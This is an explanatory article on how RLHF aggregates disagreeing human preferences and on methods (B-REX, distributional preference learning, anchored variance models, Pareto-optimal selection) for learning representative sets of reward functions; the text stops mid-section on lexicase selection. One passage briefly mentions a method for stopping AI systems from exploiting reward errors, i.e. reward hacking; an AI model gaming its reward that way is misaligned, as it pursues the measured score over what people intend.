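# Inferring a set of representative reward functions from diverse human preferences

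## What one reward function does with disagreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and researchers have also applied it to robots. RLHF depends on a reward function, a rule that scores each response, state or course of action by how desirable it is. A program estimates this rule from comparisons made by many people, who often disagree.

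The standard procedure produces one reward function even when people's preferences differ. Some researchers have tried to replace it with a small, sometimes weighted, set of reward functions meant to cover the range of values in a population. The case for such a set depends on what happens to disagreement when a single function is fitted to everyone's preferences.

### From comparisons to a policy

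A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and developers then fine-tune it on good answers written by people. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that this is not enough because good answers are expensive to write and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct example to copy. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better.

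RLHF begins with comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks one. In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, a user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the user preferred that answer.

The next step is to train a reward model, which learns to predict such choices. Engineers usually replace the final layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number, the reward, for each response. The last step is to train the policy, the system's rule for what to do. For a language model, the policy is the probability of each possible response to a prompt. Reinforcement learning makes responses with high reward more likely, while a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence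 (a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another) keeps the policy close to where it started.

To get from choices to numbers, the reward model needs an assumption about how people choose. Almost all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option over another is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

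If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the formula predicts that people choose A about 73 percent of the time. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption.

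The assumption is strong when annotators differ. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes it explicit. Each annotator judges a response by a reward common to everyone plus a personal deviation, and the formula follows if the difference between two such deviations has a standard logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair of responses. The model thus treats a person's settled values as random noise, with the same spread on every topic.

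### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's judgment but is not given to the learning system. The annotator's identity is the obvious example. Instructions can also be hidden context. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, some raters chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, and a reward model trained on both batches together has no input that shows which instruction applied. A lapse of attention also fits the definition.

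Reward models usually learn from pooled comparisons, which are pairwise judgments from many people, stored without a record of who made each one. If four people in five prefer A to B, their disagreement is reduced to a single figure, 80 percent for A. The fitting procedure then turns all these percentages into one score per option.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted reward function ranks options by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An option's Borda count here is its average chance of being preferred to another option when a randomly chosen person compares the two.

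The proof is short, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a compact version. Write p(a, c) for the share of people who prefer a to c, and σ for the logistic function in the formula above. At the best fit, no small change to any reward improves the match with the data. Setting the derivative for option a to zero gives

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c), with both sums over all options c.

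(A comparison of an option with itself counts as a tie, at one half.) The right side is the option's actual total of wins, which is its Borda count up to scale. The left side is the total that the fitted rewards predict. With the rewards of the options it is compared with held at their fitted values, the left side is a function of the option's own reward. This function is the same for every option, and it always increases, because a higher reward raises the predicted chance of winning each comparison. An option with more actual wins must therefore have a higher reward.

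Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and note several rediscoveries, most of which assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was true of the data. The version for RLHF does not need this assumption, so it holds however people came to disagree. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates it for unlimited data without regularisation.

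Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. A company trains an assistant to help school students with college admissions and asks its users which replies they find helpful. Some replies describe the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80 percent of users come from high-income families and would rather read about something else. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest the 80 percent figure, but the values in the table are added here for illustration.

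| | Aid information | Other content |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the 80 percent | 0 | 1 |
| Value to the 20 percent | 10 | 0 |
| Average utility | 2 | 0.8 |
| Share who prefer it | 20 percent | 80 percent |
| Fitted reward (aid information set to 0) | 0 | 1.39 |

Average utility, the mean of what an option is worth to each user, is 2 for aid information and 0.8 for the other content. The fitted reward is higher for the other content by 1.39, the difference at which the Bradley-Terry formula predicts an 80 percent share. The comparisons record which option students prefer but not how strongly, so the data and the fitted reward would be the same if aid information were worth 1,000 to the low-income students instead of 10.

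Policy training can then widen the gap. With the usual penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(βr), where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the two kinds of content start out equally likely, β = 1 gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. At β = 5 the odds are 1,024 to 1, so aid information almost never appears in the assistant's answers.

The fitted reward can favor an option that has neither majority support nor the highest average utility, as another case from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows. Option a is worth 10 to 60 percent of people and nothing to the rest. Option b is worth 3 to 90 percent and 1 to the others, and option c is worth 2 to everyone. Option a has the highest average utility (6, against 2.8 for b and 2 for c) and beats each rival with 60 percent of the vote. But b beats c with 90 percent, so the average chance of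 winning is 65 percent for b and 60 percent for a. The fitted reward follows this average, known as the Borda count, and ranks b first.

Other voting rules can produce different winners from the same opinions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which Borda count elects C, instant runoff elects A, and the ranked pairs method elects B. A voting rule can take effect without anyone at the company choosing it. Conitzer and colleagues object that RLHF on data from diverse sources amounts to a rather opaque way of aggregating preferences.

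Whether Borda is a bad rule is a separate question. It favours options with broad support. By Siththaranjan and colleagues' analysis, an option's score from each person is its percentile in that person's ranking, so great enthusiasm or great need counts for no more than a place at the top. Halpern and colleagues describe the result as a tendency towards compromise, and report the classic complaint that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that under Borda count annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences, but they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. And the judgment that aid information is better, at 2 against 0.8, assumes that we can compare the strength of different people's preferences, which not everybody accepts.

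The dispute does not arise if people's deviations from the average utility are independent and have the same well-behaved distribution for every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted reward then ranks options by average utility. The college-aid case does not meet this condition, because opinions of aid information vary far more than opinions of the other content. They also designed a synthetic experiment to violate it. Each option was a number from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equalled its number. From 0.8 upwards, its utility was either double its number or zero, depending on a coin flip that the learning system did not receive. Average utility rises steadily across the whole range, while the Borda count falls from about 0.9 just below the threshold to about 0.45 just above it. The learned rewards stayed close to the Borda count.

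*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures a population's average loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy that training produces. A policy that never mentions aid has a distortion of 2 / 0.8, or 2.5. Halpern and colleagues report a more general result for values between 0 and 1, where each person chooses by a Bradley-Terry formula that multiplies the difference in rewards by a factor η. When η is large, choices are nearly deterministic, and always giving the Borda winner can produce a distortion of about η in the worst case. No rule that works from one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below about half of that. Some of the loss therefore comes from the data, and a different voting rule would not recover it.

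The Borda theorem describes an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly and a separate, freely adjustable reward for each option. Real training departs from it in several ways:

- Pairs are rarely an even sample. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) contains a proof that whenever the Bradley-Terry model cannot reproduce people's preferences exactly, the fitted reward depends on which responses the sampling favours. Near-duplicates have a similar effect, since ten paraphrases of one answer give its rivals ten more contests against it.
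- A real reward model scores all responses through shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that it can then rank a response lower even though every single annotator prefers it.
- Many developers reduce the votes on each pair to a majority label before fitting. This replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which counts how many majority contests an option wins, and it discards the percentages altogether.

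A deployed reward model is therefore unlikely to reproduce Borda counts exactly, but none of these departures recovers who preferred what, or how strongly.

### Disagreement is not uncertainty

A natural response is to fit several reward functions and look at how much they differ. The differences can have two distinct causes, which methods in this field often don't separate.

Suppose the company collects 100 comparisons between aid information and other content. The observed share preferring the other content would typically be within about four percentage points of the true 80 percent. With 10,000 comparisons, the typical error falls to 0.4 points. This is uncertainty about one quantity, and more data reduces it. But one user in five prefers aid information, and that disagreement between people would remain after a million comparisons. Statisticians call the reducible kind of spread epistemic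 and the irreducible kind aleatoric.

An ensemble, a group of models that learn the same task separately, mostly measures uncertainty. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preference dataset and found that they gave noticeably different scores to the same responses. The variance across the ten ranged from 3 to 14, with a mean above 4 on each of four test sets. The paper attributes these differences to limited data and the randomness of training, so the ten models do not correspond to ten kinds of people. With enough comparisons from the college-aid users, all ten would rank other content above aid information, and none would represent the low-income students.

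The opposite mistake is to treat disagreement as a sign of unreliability. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the two kinds of spread separately, but treats differing annotations as noisy samples of one reward and combines both measures into a single confidence-adjusted score for each action. This may be sensible for stopping a system from exploiting errors in its reward, but it is less sensible for representing a population, because an action that divides people and an action that nobody has tested call for different remedies. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a study of content moderation, points to a growing literature that treats disagreement among annotators as useful information, especially on toxicity, where an annotator's identity and beliefs shape the judgment.

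Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed alongside their theorem, is meant to capture disagreement among annotators rather than uncertainty from limited data. But the spread in estimated rewards that remains with unlimited data does not come only from differences in values. Liu and colleagues describe models in which annotators share one reward function and differ only in how reliably they follow it. More data does not remove the spread caused by careless annotators either, and pooled comparisons cannot in general distinguish a careless population from a divided one.

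### What a representative set should do

With a representative set of reward functions, a developer could use a few examples of a user's choices to find the reward function, and so the policy, that suits that user. The developer could also score any policy with every reward function in the set, which would reveal serious harm to one group that an average could hide.

Both uses come from *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024), and both depend on coverage, which means that the set should include a reward function for every group. A group is made up of people who would rank the options in the same way, whether or not they share a demographic trait. The low-income students in the example form a group because of how they rank the replies, and a wealthy student with the same ranking would belong to it too. Coverage applies regardless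 of a group's size, so the set should represent a group of 1 percent as well as a group of 60 percent.

Another requirement is proportion, meaning that each group gets its share. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) requires that, on every comparison, the weighted share of reward functions preferring a response equal the share of annotators who prefer it. Two reward functions with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would do this for the college-aid users. Without weights, the same two would cover both groups but overstate the minority. A set can also be nearly proportional without covering every group. If it leaves out a group of 1 percent and represents everyone else correctly, it misstates the share on any comparison by at most one percentage point, so the omission would barely affect a measure of proportion.

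Each member should also be coherent, meaning that it represents one point of view that somebody could hold across all the options. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues show how storing a separate spread of values for each option instead fails when a system acts in several steps. Suppose there are two groups of equal size and three states. States A and B are each worth 1 to the first group and 0 to the second, while C is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second. All three states have the same spread of values, since half the people value each state at 1 and half at 0. But going through A and B gives the first group 2 and the second nothing, while going through B and C gives each group 1. Only a method that keeps each group's values together can distinguish the unfair course from the fair one. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues acknowledge that the problem does not arise for a chatbot that gives a single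 reply, because a risk measure can be calculated from the spread of values for that reply alone.

Finally, the set should stay small. A reward function for every annotator would satisfy the other demands, but nobody observes those functions, and each one in the set may need its own trained policy. Halpern and colleagues add that smaller sets generalise better from limited data. They also give a normative reason, which is that a system that fits itself to each individual may reinforce biases and create echo chambers, and a small set limits this. But if the set has fewer reward functions than the population has groups, some group won't have its own.

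## Two early ways to represent a spread of rewards

Two early methods represent a spread of possible rewards instead of fitting a single one. Bayesian reward extrapolation (B-REX), published in 2020, draws thousands of complete reward functions consistent with the comparisons. Distributional preference learning (DPL), published in 2023, trains one model that gives each response a range of values instead of a single number. Researchers have since used both as baselines for methods that build a representative set, but each lacks something that such a set needs.

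### Sampling reward functions with B-REX

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) developed B-REX in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. In imitation learning, a system learns a task from demonstrations, but it can misjudge what the demonstrator wanted. They therefore looked for a way to produce many plausible reward functions and check how a policy would do under each.

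B-REX is a Bayesian method. It multiplies each candidate reward function's prior (its plausibility before any data) by its likelihood (the probability of the recorded comparisons if the candidate were correct). The resulting distribution over candidates is the posterior. Earlier Bayesian methods had to work out the best behaviour under each candidate before they could calculate its likelihood, which took more than ten hours per candidate for an Atari game. B-REX relies on comparisons between demonstrations, so it can score a candidate without playing the game.

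It starts with a neural network that turns each state of the game, represented by four consecutive screen images, into 64 numbers called features. The network learns by predicting, among other things, which action the player took between two states and how much time separates them. It also learns from the ranking of the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues then froze the network and made the reward of a state s a weighted sum of its features:

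R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of features and w is a list of 64 weights. Each choice of w gives a different reward function. The reward for a whole demonstration is w · Φ, where Φ is the sum of the features over all its states. The program needs to calculate Φ only once for each demonstration, which makes the rest of the procedure fast.

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of each recorded result, using w · Φ as the reward for each demonstration. The likelihood of w is the product of these probabilities.

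The last step is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the candidates. It starts at a random w of length 1. At each step the program adds a little random noise to the weights, scales them back to length 1, and compares the new candidate's posterior with the old one's. If the new posterior is higher, the walk moves to the new candidate. If it is lower, the walk moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old, and otherwise stays where it is. In the long run the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the candidates it has visited serve as samples from the posterior. Brown and colleagues ran 200,000 steps, dropped the first 5,000 and kept only some of the rest. With 66 comparisons, 100,000 steps took about five minutes on a laptop.

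The main test used five Atari games. For each game, B-REX received 12 demonstrations from partly trained agents. It was given their ranking by game score, which yields 66 ranked pairs, but not the scores. Brown and colleagues then trained a policy on the average of the sampled reward functions and compared it with the best demonstration and with T-REX, an earlier method that fits one reward function to the same rankings.

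| Game | Best demonstration | B-REX (average reward) | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 1,033 |

B-REX beat the best demonstration in all five games and beat T-REX in three of them. But these policies learned from the average of the samples, so the scores provide evidence about that average but little about the spread around it.

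Another test did use the spread. In Beam Rider, a policy that never presses a button survives until the game times out but scores nothing. Its average predicted return over the samples was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four policies that played. At the 5th percentile, however, the idle policy's return was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for that playing policy. Some of the sampled reward functions gave the idle policy a very low return, which the average did not show.

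The check was less reliable in other games. In Seaquest, idling looked good even at the 5th percentile. In Breakout, the policy with the worst 5th percentile, −370, was an excellent player with a true score of 401. Brown and colleagues suggest that it looked risky because none of the demonstrations resembled its play. When they added one game by this policy and one by an idle policy to the ranking and ran B-REX again, the good player's 5th percentile rose to 289 and the idle policy's fell from 1.0 to −13.5. Two more demonstrations greatly changed the spread, as one would expect if it came from a shortage of evidence.

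### Why the samples leave out a minority

The game scores gave one correct ranking in each of these tests, so nobody disagreed. When people disagree, B-REX behaves differently from a representative set.

Suppose that 1,000 people compare a with b, that 600 prefer a, and that the difference d between the two rewards can take any value, with none favoured in advance. Writing σ for the logistic function, the log-likelihood of d is

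600 log σ(d) + 400 log(1 − σ(d)).

The log-likelihood peaks where σ(d) = 0.6, at d = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. Its curvature there is 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 240, so the standard deviation of the posterior is about 1/√240, or 0.065. A sample gives b the higher reward only if its d is negative, which would put it more than six standard deviations below the peak. Practically every sample therefore gives a the higher reward, although 40 percent of the people prefer b.

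With fewer votes and the same split, more of the samples prefer b:

| Number of votes | People who prefer b | Standard deviation of d | Samples that prefer b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 percent | 0.65 | about 25 percent |
| 100 | 40 percent | 0.20 | about 2 percent |
| 1,000 | 40 percent | 0.065 | fewer than one in a billion |

The population is equally divided in all three rows, and only the amount of data changes. The dissenting samples vanish as the amount of data grows, so the spread of the posterior measures uncertainty about one shared reward function.

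Each sample predicts that 40 percent of choices will go to b, but only as noise around a common preference for a. None of the samples is a reward function that would suit someone who consistently puts b first.

B-REX constrains d by fixing the length of w, but the minority still disappears. If some weights put a ahead of b by d, reversing the sign of each weight puts b ahead by d. Each vote for a multiplies the likelihood of the original weights relative to the reversed ones by e^d, and each vote for b divides it by e^d. With 200 more votes for a than for b, the original weights are e^(200d) times as likely as the reversed ones, or about 485 million times as likely even when d is only 0.1. Because the likelihood of each reward function depends on all the votes, the majority's votes count against any reward function that a member of the minority might hold.

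The samples can also miss a group when the population is evenly split. In a synthetic test by Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, they contained a suitable reward function for only one of two equal groups. This is not a flaw in B-REX as a tool for learning one demonstrator's goal. Brown and colleagues state that their safety bounds depend on accurate preferences, good features, and a random walk that explores the posterior quickly. A divided population has no single set of accurate preferences for the samples to converge on.

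### A distribution for each response

DPL is meant to represent the disagreement itself. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two forms of the model, which differ in the shape of the distribution.

The mean-and-variance form assumes a normal distribution. For each response a, a neural network outputs a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation s(a). To predict a comparison, the model draws one value for a and another for b, independently, and the higher value wins. The difference between two independent normal values is also normal, so the probability that a wins is

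Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) ),

where Φ now stands for the cumulative normal distribution. The loss for a comparison that a won is minus the logarithm of this probability. Training lowers the loss either by moving the two means apart or by changing the standard deviations. A wide distribution pulls the prediction towards 50 percent, so responses that win and lose erratically tend to get one.

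The categorical form makes no assumption about the shape. It uses a fixed scale of evenly spaced values (ten, from 0 to 1, in the experiments), and the network outputs a probability p for each value. The loss when a beats b is

−log Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ | a) p(uⱼ | b) × (1 if uᵢ > uⱼ, ½ if they are equal, 0 otherwise).

The double sum adds up the probabilities of all pairs of values in which a's value is higher than b's. This form can represent a response that half the people love and half hate, whereas a normal distribution would put most of its probability in the middle. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that training was more stable with a small bonus for spreading the probability over several values, but the bonus itself pushes the model slightly towards wider distributions.

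In the synthetic problem where a hidden coin flip decides the value of every option from 0.8 upwards, DPL correctly produced wide distributions for those options.

For a whole dataset, they borrowed a measure from regression, the share of variance explained:

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[s(a)²])

The numerator measures how much the means differ from one response to another. The denominator is the numerator plus the average variance within a single response. An r² of 1 would mean that the response alone determines its value, and 1 − r² is the share of the variance that Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute to hidden context.

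They tested the measure on HH-RLHF, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels. In the original data, the type of prompt often revealed which labeling instruction applied. To remove this clue, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. The r² values were as follows.

| Labels used in training | Mean-and-variance form | Categorical form |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
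| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both mixed | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the two criteria lowered r² in both forms, so DPL detected the hidden context without any label for it. The absolute numbers are harder to use because an r² of 0.53 indicates mixed criteria in one form and a single criterion in the other. A developer would therefore need a comparable dataset without hidden context as a baseline. r² also does not identify what the hidden context is. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels only 63 percent of the time when it applied the same criterion, which was similar to the agreement between researchers and annotators in the original data. Such noise lowers r² just as a difference in values does.

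Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the lower tail of the distributions to make a reward model more cautious about harmful replies. Like r², this use requires only that a wide distribution indicate a problem. Reading the distributions as the actual spread of values in the population requires more, and the independent draws make that reading harder to justify.

The college-aid example shows why. Aid information has a value of 10 for 20 percent of students and 0 for the other 80 percent, while the alternative content has a value of 0 for the first group and 1 for the second. If the categorical model had learned exactly these distributions, it would draw a 10 for aid information 20 percent of the time, and aid would win each of those comparisons. It would also draw a 0 for both options 16 percent of the time and count half of those ties as wins for aid. It would therefore predict that 28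 percent of students prefer aid information, when the true figure is 20 percent. The extra wins come from pairing one student's value for aid with another student's value for the alternative.

The normal form does worse on this example. With the true means (2 and 0.8) and the true variances (16 and 0.16), it predicts that 62 percent of students prefer aid information. It can match the recorded 20 percent only by giving aid information the lower mean. The fitted means therefore rank the two options as an ordinary reward model would, and they are no better as estimates of average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when DPL recovers the true distributions.

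### Fixing the level and the scale

Even if everyone's values followed independent normal distributions, the comparisons would not determine all of their means and variances. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that predicted choices stay the same if we add the same constant to every mean, or multiply every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. For example, if two responses have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, the model predicts that 76 percent of people will choose the first. It predicts the same if the means are 10 and 0 and the standard deviations are 10.

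This ambiguity alone is fairly mild, because a common shift and a common factor leave the ranking of responses unchanged, whether by mean or by any quantile, and cancel out of r². The problem is more serious when people compare only responses to the same prompt, as they usually do. The shift and the factor could then differ between prompts without affecting any prediction, so the comparisons alone could not show which prompts are the most divisive. With only one pair of responses per prompt, they cannot even show which of the two divides people. For example, an 80 percent share for a over b fits a mean difference of 0.84 and a total variance of 1, but that variance could belong almost entirely to either response. The model's estimates then depend on patterns its network has learned from other prompts.

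Fang and colleagues saw a symptom of this when they trained the normal model on HelpSteer2, a dataset with several annotators per comparison. The model's means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, so the standard deviation added little information beyond the mean.

Their remedy is to collect some judgments of single responses alongside the comparisons. Each of these judgments records whether a response clears two fixed thresholds, or anchors, which amounts to grading it as bad, normal or good. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the lower and upper thresholds, and let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the response clears them. Converting each probability to a position on the standard normal curve, z = Φ⁻¹(q), gives two equations in two unknowns, with the solution

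s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s z₁.

With thresholds of 0 and 1, if 84 percent of judgments put a response above the lower threshold and 50 percent put it above the upper one, then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1. If only 69 percent put a second response above the lower threshold, and 50 percent again put it above the upper one, then z₁ is about 0.5. The mean is still 1, but the standard deviation is 2. The second response is more divisive, which can be inferred from its grades without comparing it to any other response.

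Fang and colleagues add a loss for the grades to the loss for the comparisons. The comparison loss uses the share of annotators who chose each response, not a majority label. In simulations, the anchored model recovered both the means and the variances, while models trained on comparisons alone did not.

The tests on real data are less conclusive. The table gives some of the accuracy figures for reward models built on a small Llama 3.2 model and trained on MultiPref, another dataset with several annotators per comparison. The RewardBench and PPE-P benchmarks measure how often a reward model picks the preferred response.

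| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 71.7 percent | 59.3 percent |
| Normal, no anchors | 73.2 percent | 57.7 percent |
| Normal, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4 percent | 58.2 percent |

Anchors improved accuracy on RewardBench by about seven points, but the anchored model was still less accurate than the plain Bradley-Terry model on PPE-P. On the three other datasets, anchored models generally did better on both benchmarks.

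In these tests, Fang and colleagues derived all the anchor labels from scores given by another reward model or by language models acting as judges, rather than from the annotators. They set the thresholds at chosen quantiles of those scores. The proof, however, assumes that the grades and the comparisons reflect the same underlying values. One judge's scores cannot show how widely a population's opinions of a response vary. They do contain information about its quality that the models without anchors did not receive, which may account for part of the gain. A fairer test would have the annotators grade the responses themselves, though it would also have to assume that "good" means the same to all of them.

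### What separate distributions lose

Even if the anchors work perfectly and the model recovers the exact distribution of values for every response, it does not identify which people hold which values. It therefore cannot supply the coherent points of view that a representative set needs.

In the three-state example from Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, one group values only states A and B, and the other values only C. The reward in every state has a mean of ½ and a variance of ¼. The obvious way to evaluate a course of action from separate distributions for each state is to draw each state's reward independently and add the draws.

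| Course | First group gets | Second group gets | Result of adding independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 2 | 0 | 0, 1 or 2, with chances of ¼, ½ and ¼ |
| B, then C | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 or 2, with chances of ¼, ½ and ¼ |

Going through A and B leaves half the population with nothing, while going through B and C leaves everyone with something. The calculation from independent draws wrongly puts the share with nothing at a quarter for both courses.

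The missing quantity is the covariance, which measures whether the people who value one state highly also value the other. For two states X and Y,

Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 Cov(X, Y).

The covariance of A and B is +¼, since the same people like both, so the variance of their total is 1. The covariance of B and C is −¼, so the variance of their total is 0. Separate distributions contain no covariances, and treating them all as zero gives ½ in each case. Each B-REX sample is a complete reward function that applies to every state, so it preserves the relationships between values, but B-REX fails to represent the minority. DPL can represent the minority's reaction to each response, but not how reactions to different responses are related.

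The loss does not matter when a decision about one reply depends only on the distribution of values for that reply. But the link is needed to work out what share of people prefer one reply to another, because that depends on how each person values both. This is why the model predicted 28 percent in the college-aid example. Personalisation requires the link too, because a developer who learns that a user liked one reply cannot work out from separate distributions what else that user would like. The link also matters over many replies, even when a chatbot gives them one at a time. If a tenth of people dislike each reply, separate distributions cannot show whether it is the same people every time.

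## Selecting Pareto-optimal reward functions

B-REX loses the minority's preferences because it scores each reward function on everyone's comparisons combined. Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL), which Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues proposed in 2024 and revised in February 2025, instead treats each recorded comparison as a separate objective and looks for reward functions that do well on different combinations of them. Like a B-REX sample, each member of the resulting set is a complete reward function. POPL doesn't require information about who made each comparison or how many groups there are.

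One option dominates another if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. An option is Pareto-optimal if no alternative dominates it. In POPL, each comparison is a criterion, and a reward function passes it by giving the higher reward to the response the annotator preferred. A reward function is therefore Pareto-optimal if no other candidate passes all the same comparisons and at least one more. In the college-aid example, a reward function that ranks aid information above other content fails 80 percent of the comparisons between the two, but any reward function that passes those must fail the other 20 percent. Neither dominates the other, even though one passes four times as many comparisons.

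### Filtering by one comparison at a time

POPL finds these reward functions with lexicase selection, a technique from evolutionary computing. Evolutionary programs improve a pool of candidate solutions by repeatedly picking some and varying them at random. They usually pick by average score over many test cases. La Cava, Helmuth and colleagues (2017) point out in *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection* that averaging can eliminate a candidate that is best on a difficult case but poor overall. Lexicase selection instead takes the cases one at a time, in random order, and after each case keeps only the candidates that did best on it.

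One cycle of POPL works as follows:

1. Start with a pool of candidate reward functions. In the first cycle they are random.
2. Shuffle the comparisons.
3. Take the first comparison and remove every candidate that fails it. If all the remaining candidates fail, skip the comparison and remove none.
4. Continue with the next comparison until one candidate remains or the comparisons run out. If several candidates remain, choose one of them at random.
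5. Restore the full pool and repeat steps 2 to 4, with a new shuffle each time, until there are as many winners as there were candidates. The same candidate can win many times.
6. Add Gaussian noise to the weights of each winner. The altered winners form the next pool.

After a fixed number of cycles, the final pool (or a random sample from it) is the representative set. New reward functions come only from the noise, since selection only copies existing candidates.

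The skip rule in step 3 handles disagreement. If every remaining candidate fails a comparison, that comparison probably conflicts with one earlier in the shuffle, and the earlier one takes priority. Standard lexicase selection already has this effect because it keeps all candidates that tie for the best result in the current pool, including when they all fail.

As a small example, suppose the company has three comparisons. In the first, a low-income student preferred aid information to other content. In the second, a high-income student preferred the other content. In the third, someone preferred a reply with the correct application deadline to one with the wrong deadline. The pool contains four candidates.

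| Candidate | 1: aid over other content | 2: other content over aid | 3: correct over wrong deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | fail | pass |
| B | fail | pass | pass |
| C | pass | fail | fail |
| D | fail | pass | fail |

If the shuffle gives the order 1, 2, 3, the first comparison removes B and D. A and C both fail comparison 2, so the program skips it. Comparison 3 removes C, and A wins. If the order is 3, 2, 1, comparison 3 removes C and D, comparison 2 removes A, and B wins. Across all six orders, A wins whenever comparison 1 comes before comparison 2, and B wins otherwise, so each wins half the time. C and D never win, because A dominates C and B dominates D.

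Now suppose the dataset contains four copies of comparison 2 for every copy of comparison 1, as it would with an 80 percent majority. Whichever comparison comes first in the shuffle decides between A and B, so A is selected 20 percent of the time. Unlike the minority's share of B-REX samples, this share does not depend on how many votes the company has.

A very small group can still drop out by chance. If a group supplies a share q of the contested comparisons, the probability that one of its comparisons comes first at least once in N selections is 1 − (1 − q)^N. La Cava and colleagues apply this formula to a single case and find that, with 1,433 cases and 1,000 selections, a given case has only an even chance of ever coming first. If a group supplies 1 percent of the contested comparisons, a pool of 100 would miss it in 37 percent of cycles, while a pool of 1,000 would miss it about once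 in 23,000 cycles. If the group's reward function disappears from the pool, only the random noise can bring it back.

### Passing by chance

Annotators make mistakes, and under a strict test one mislabelled comparison could eliminate a good candidate. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues therefore let a candidate pass each comparison with a probability that depends on how likely the recorded choice is under that candidate. For example, if the Bradley-Terry formula gives the recorded choice a probability of 73 percent, the candidate could pass 73 percent of the time. A candidate that strongly disagrees with a label will usually fail, but one that is nearly indifferent has a fair chance of passing.

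This tolerance weakens the guarantee, proved by La Cava and colleagues, that lexicase selection never picks a dominated candidate when the results are fixed. The guarantee holds because the dominating candidate survives every filter that the dominated one survives, and at least one filter removes the dominated candidate but not the other. If passing is random, A may fail the deadline comparison by chance while C passes it, and C can then win. Dominated reward functions are less likely to win than the ones that dominate them, but they can still enter the set.

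By the same theorem, a winner must also be best or tied for best on at least one case. With graded scores, this excludes some good compromises. In one example from La Cava and colleagues, five programs have the following errors on four cases (lower is better).

| Program | Errors on the four cases | Average error | Chance of winning a selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 4, 2 | 2.5 | 25 percent |
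| 2 | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2.75 | 33 percent |
| 4 | 0, 2, 5, 5 | 3.0 | 21 percent |
| 5 | 0, 3, 5, 2 | 2.5 | 21 percent |

Program 2 is never selected, even though it ties for the lowest average error and no other program dominates it. It shares the lowest error on the second case with three other programs, and whichever case comes next eliminates it.

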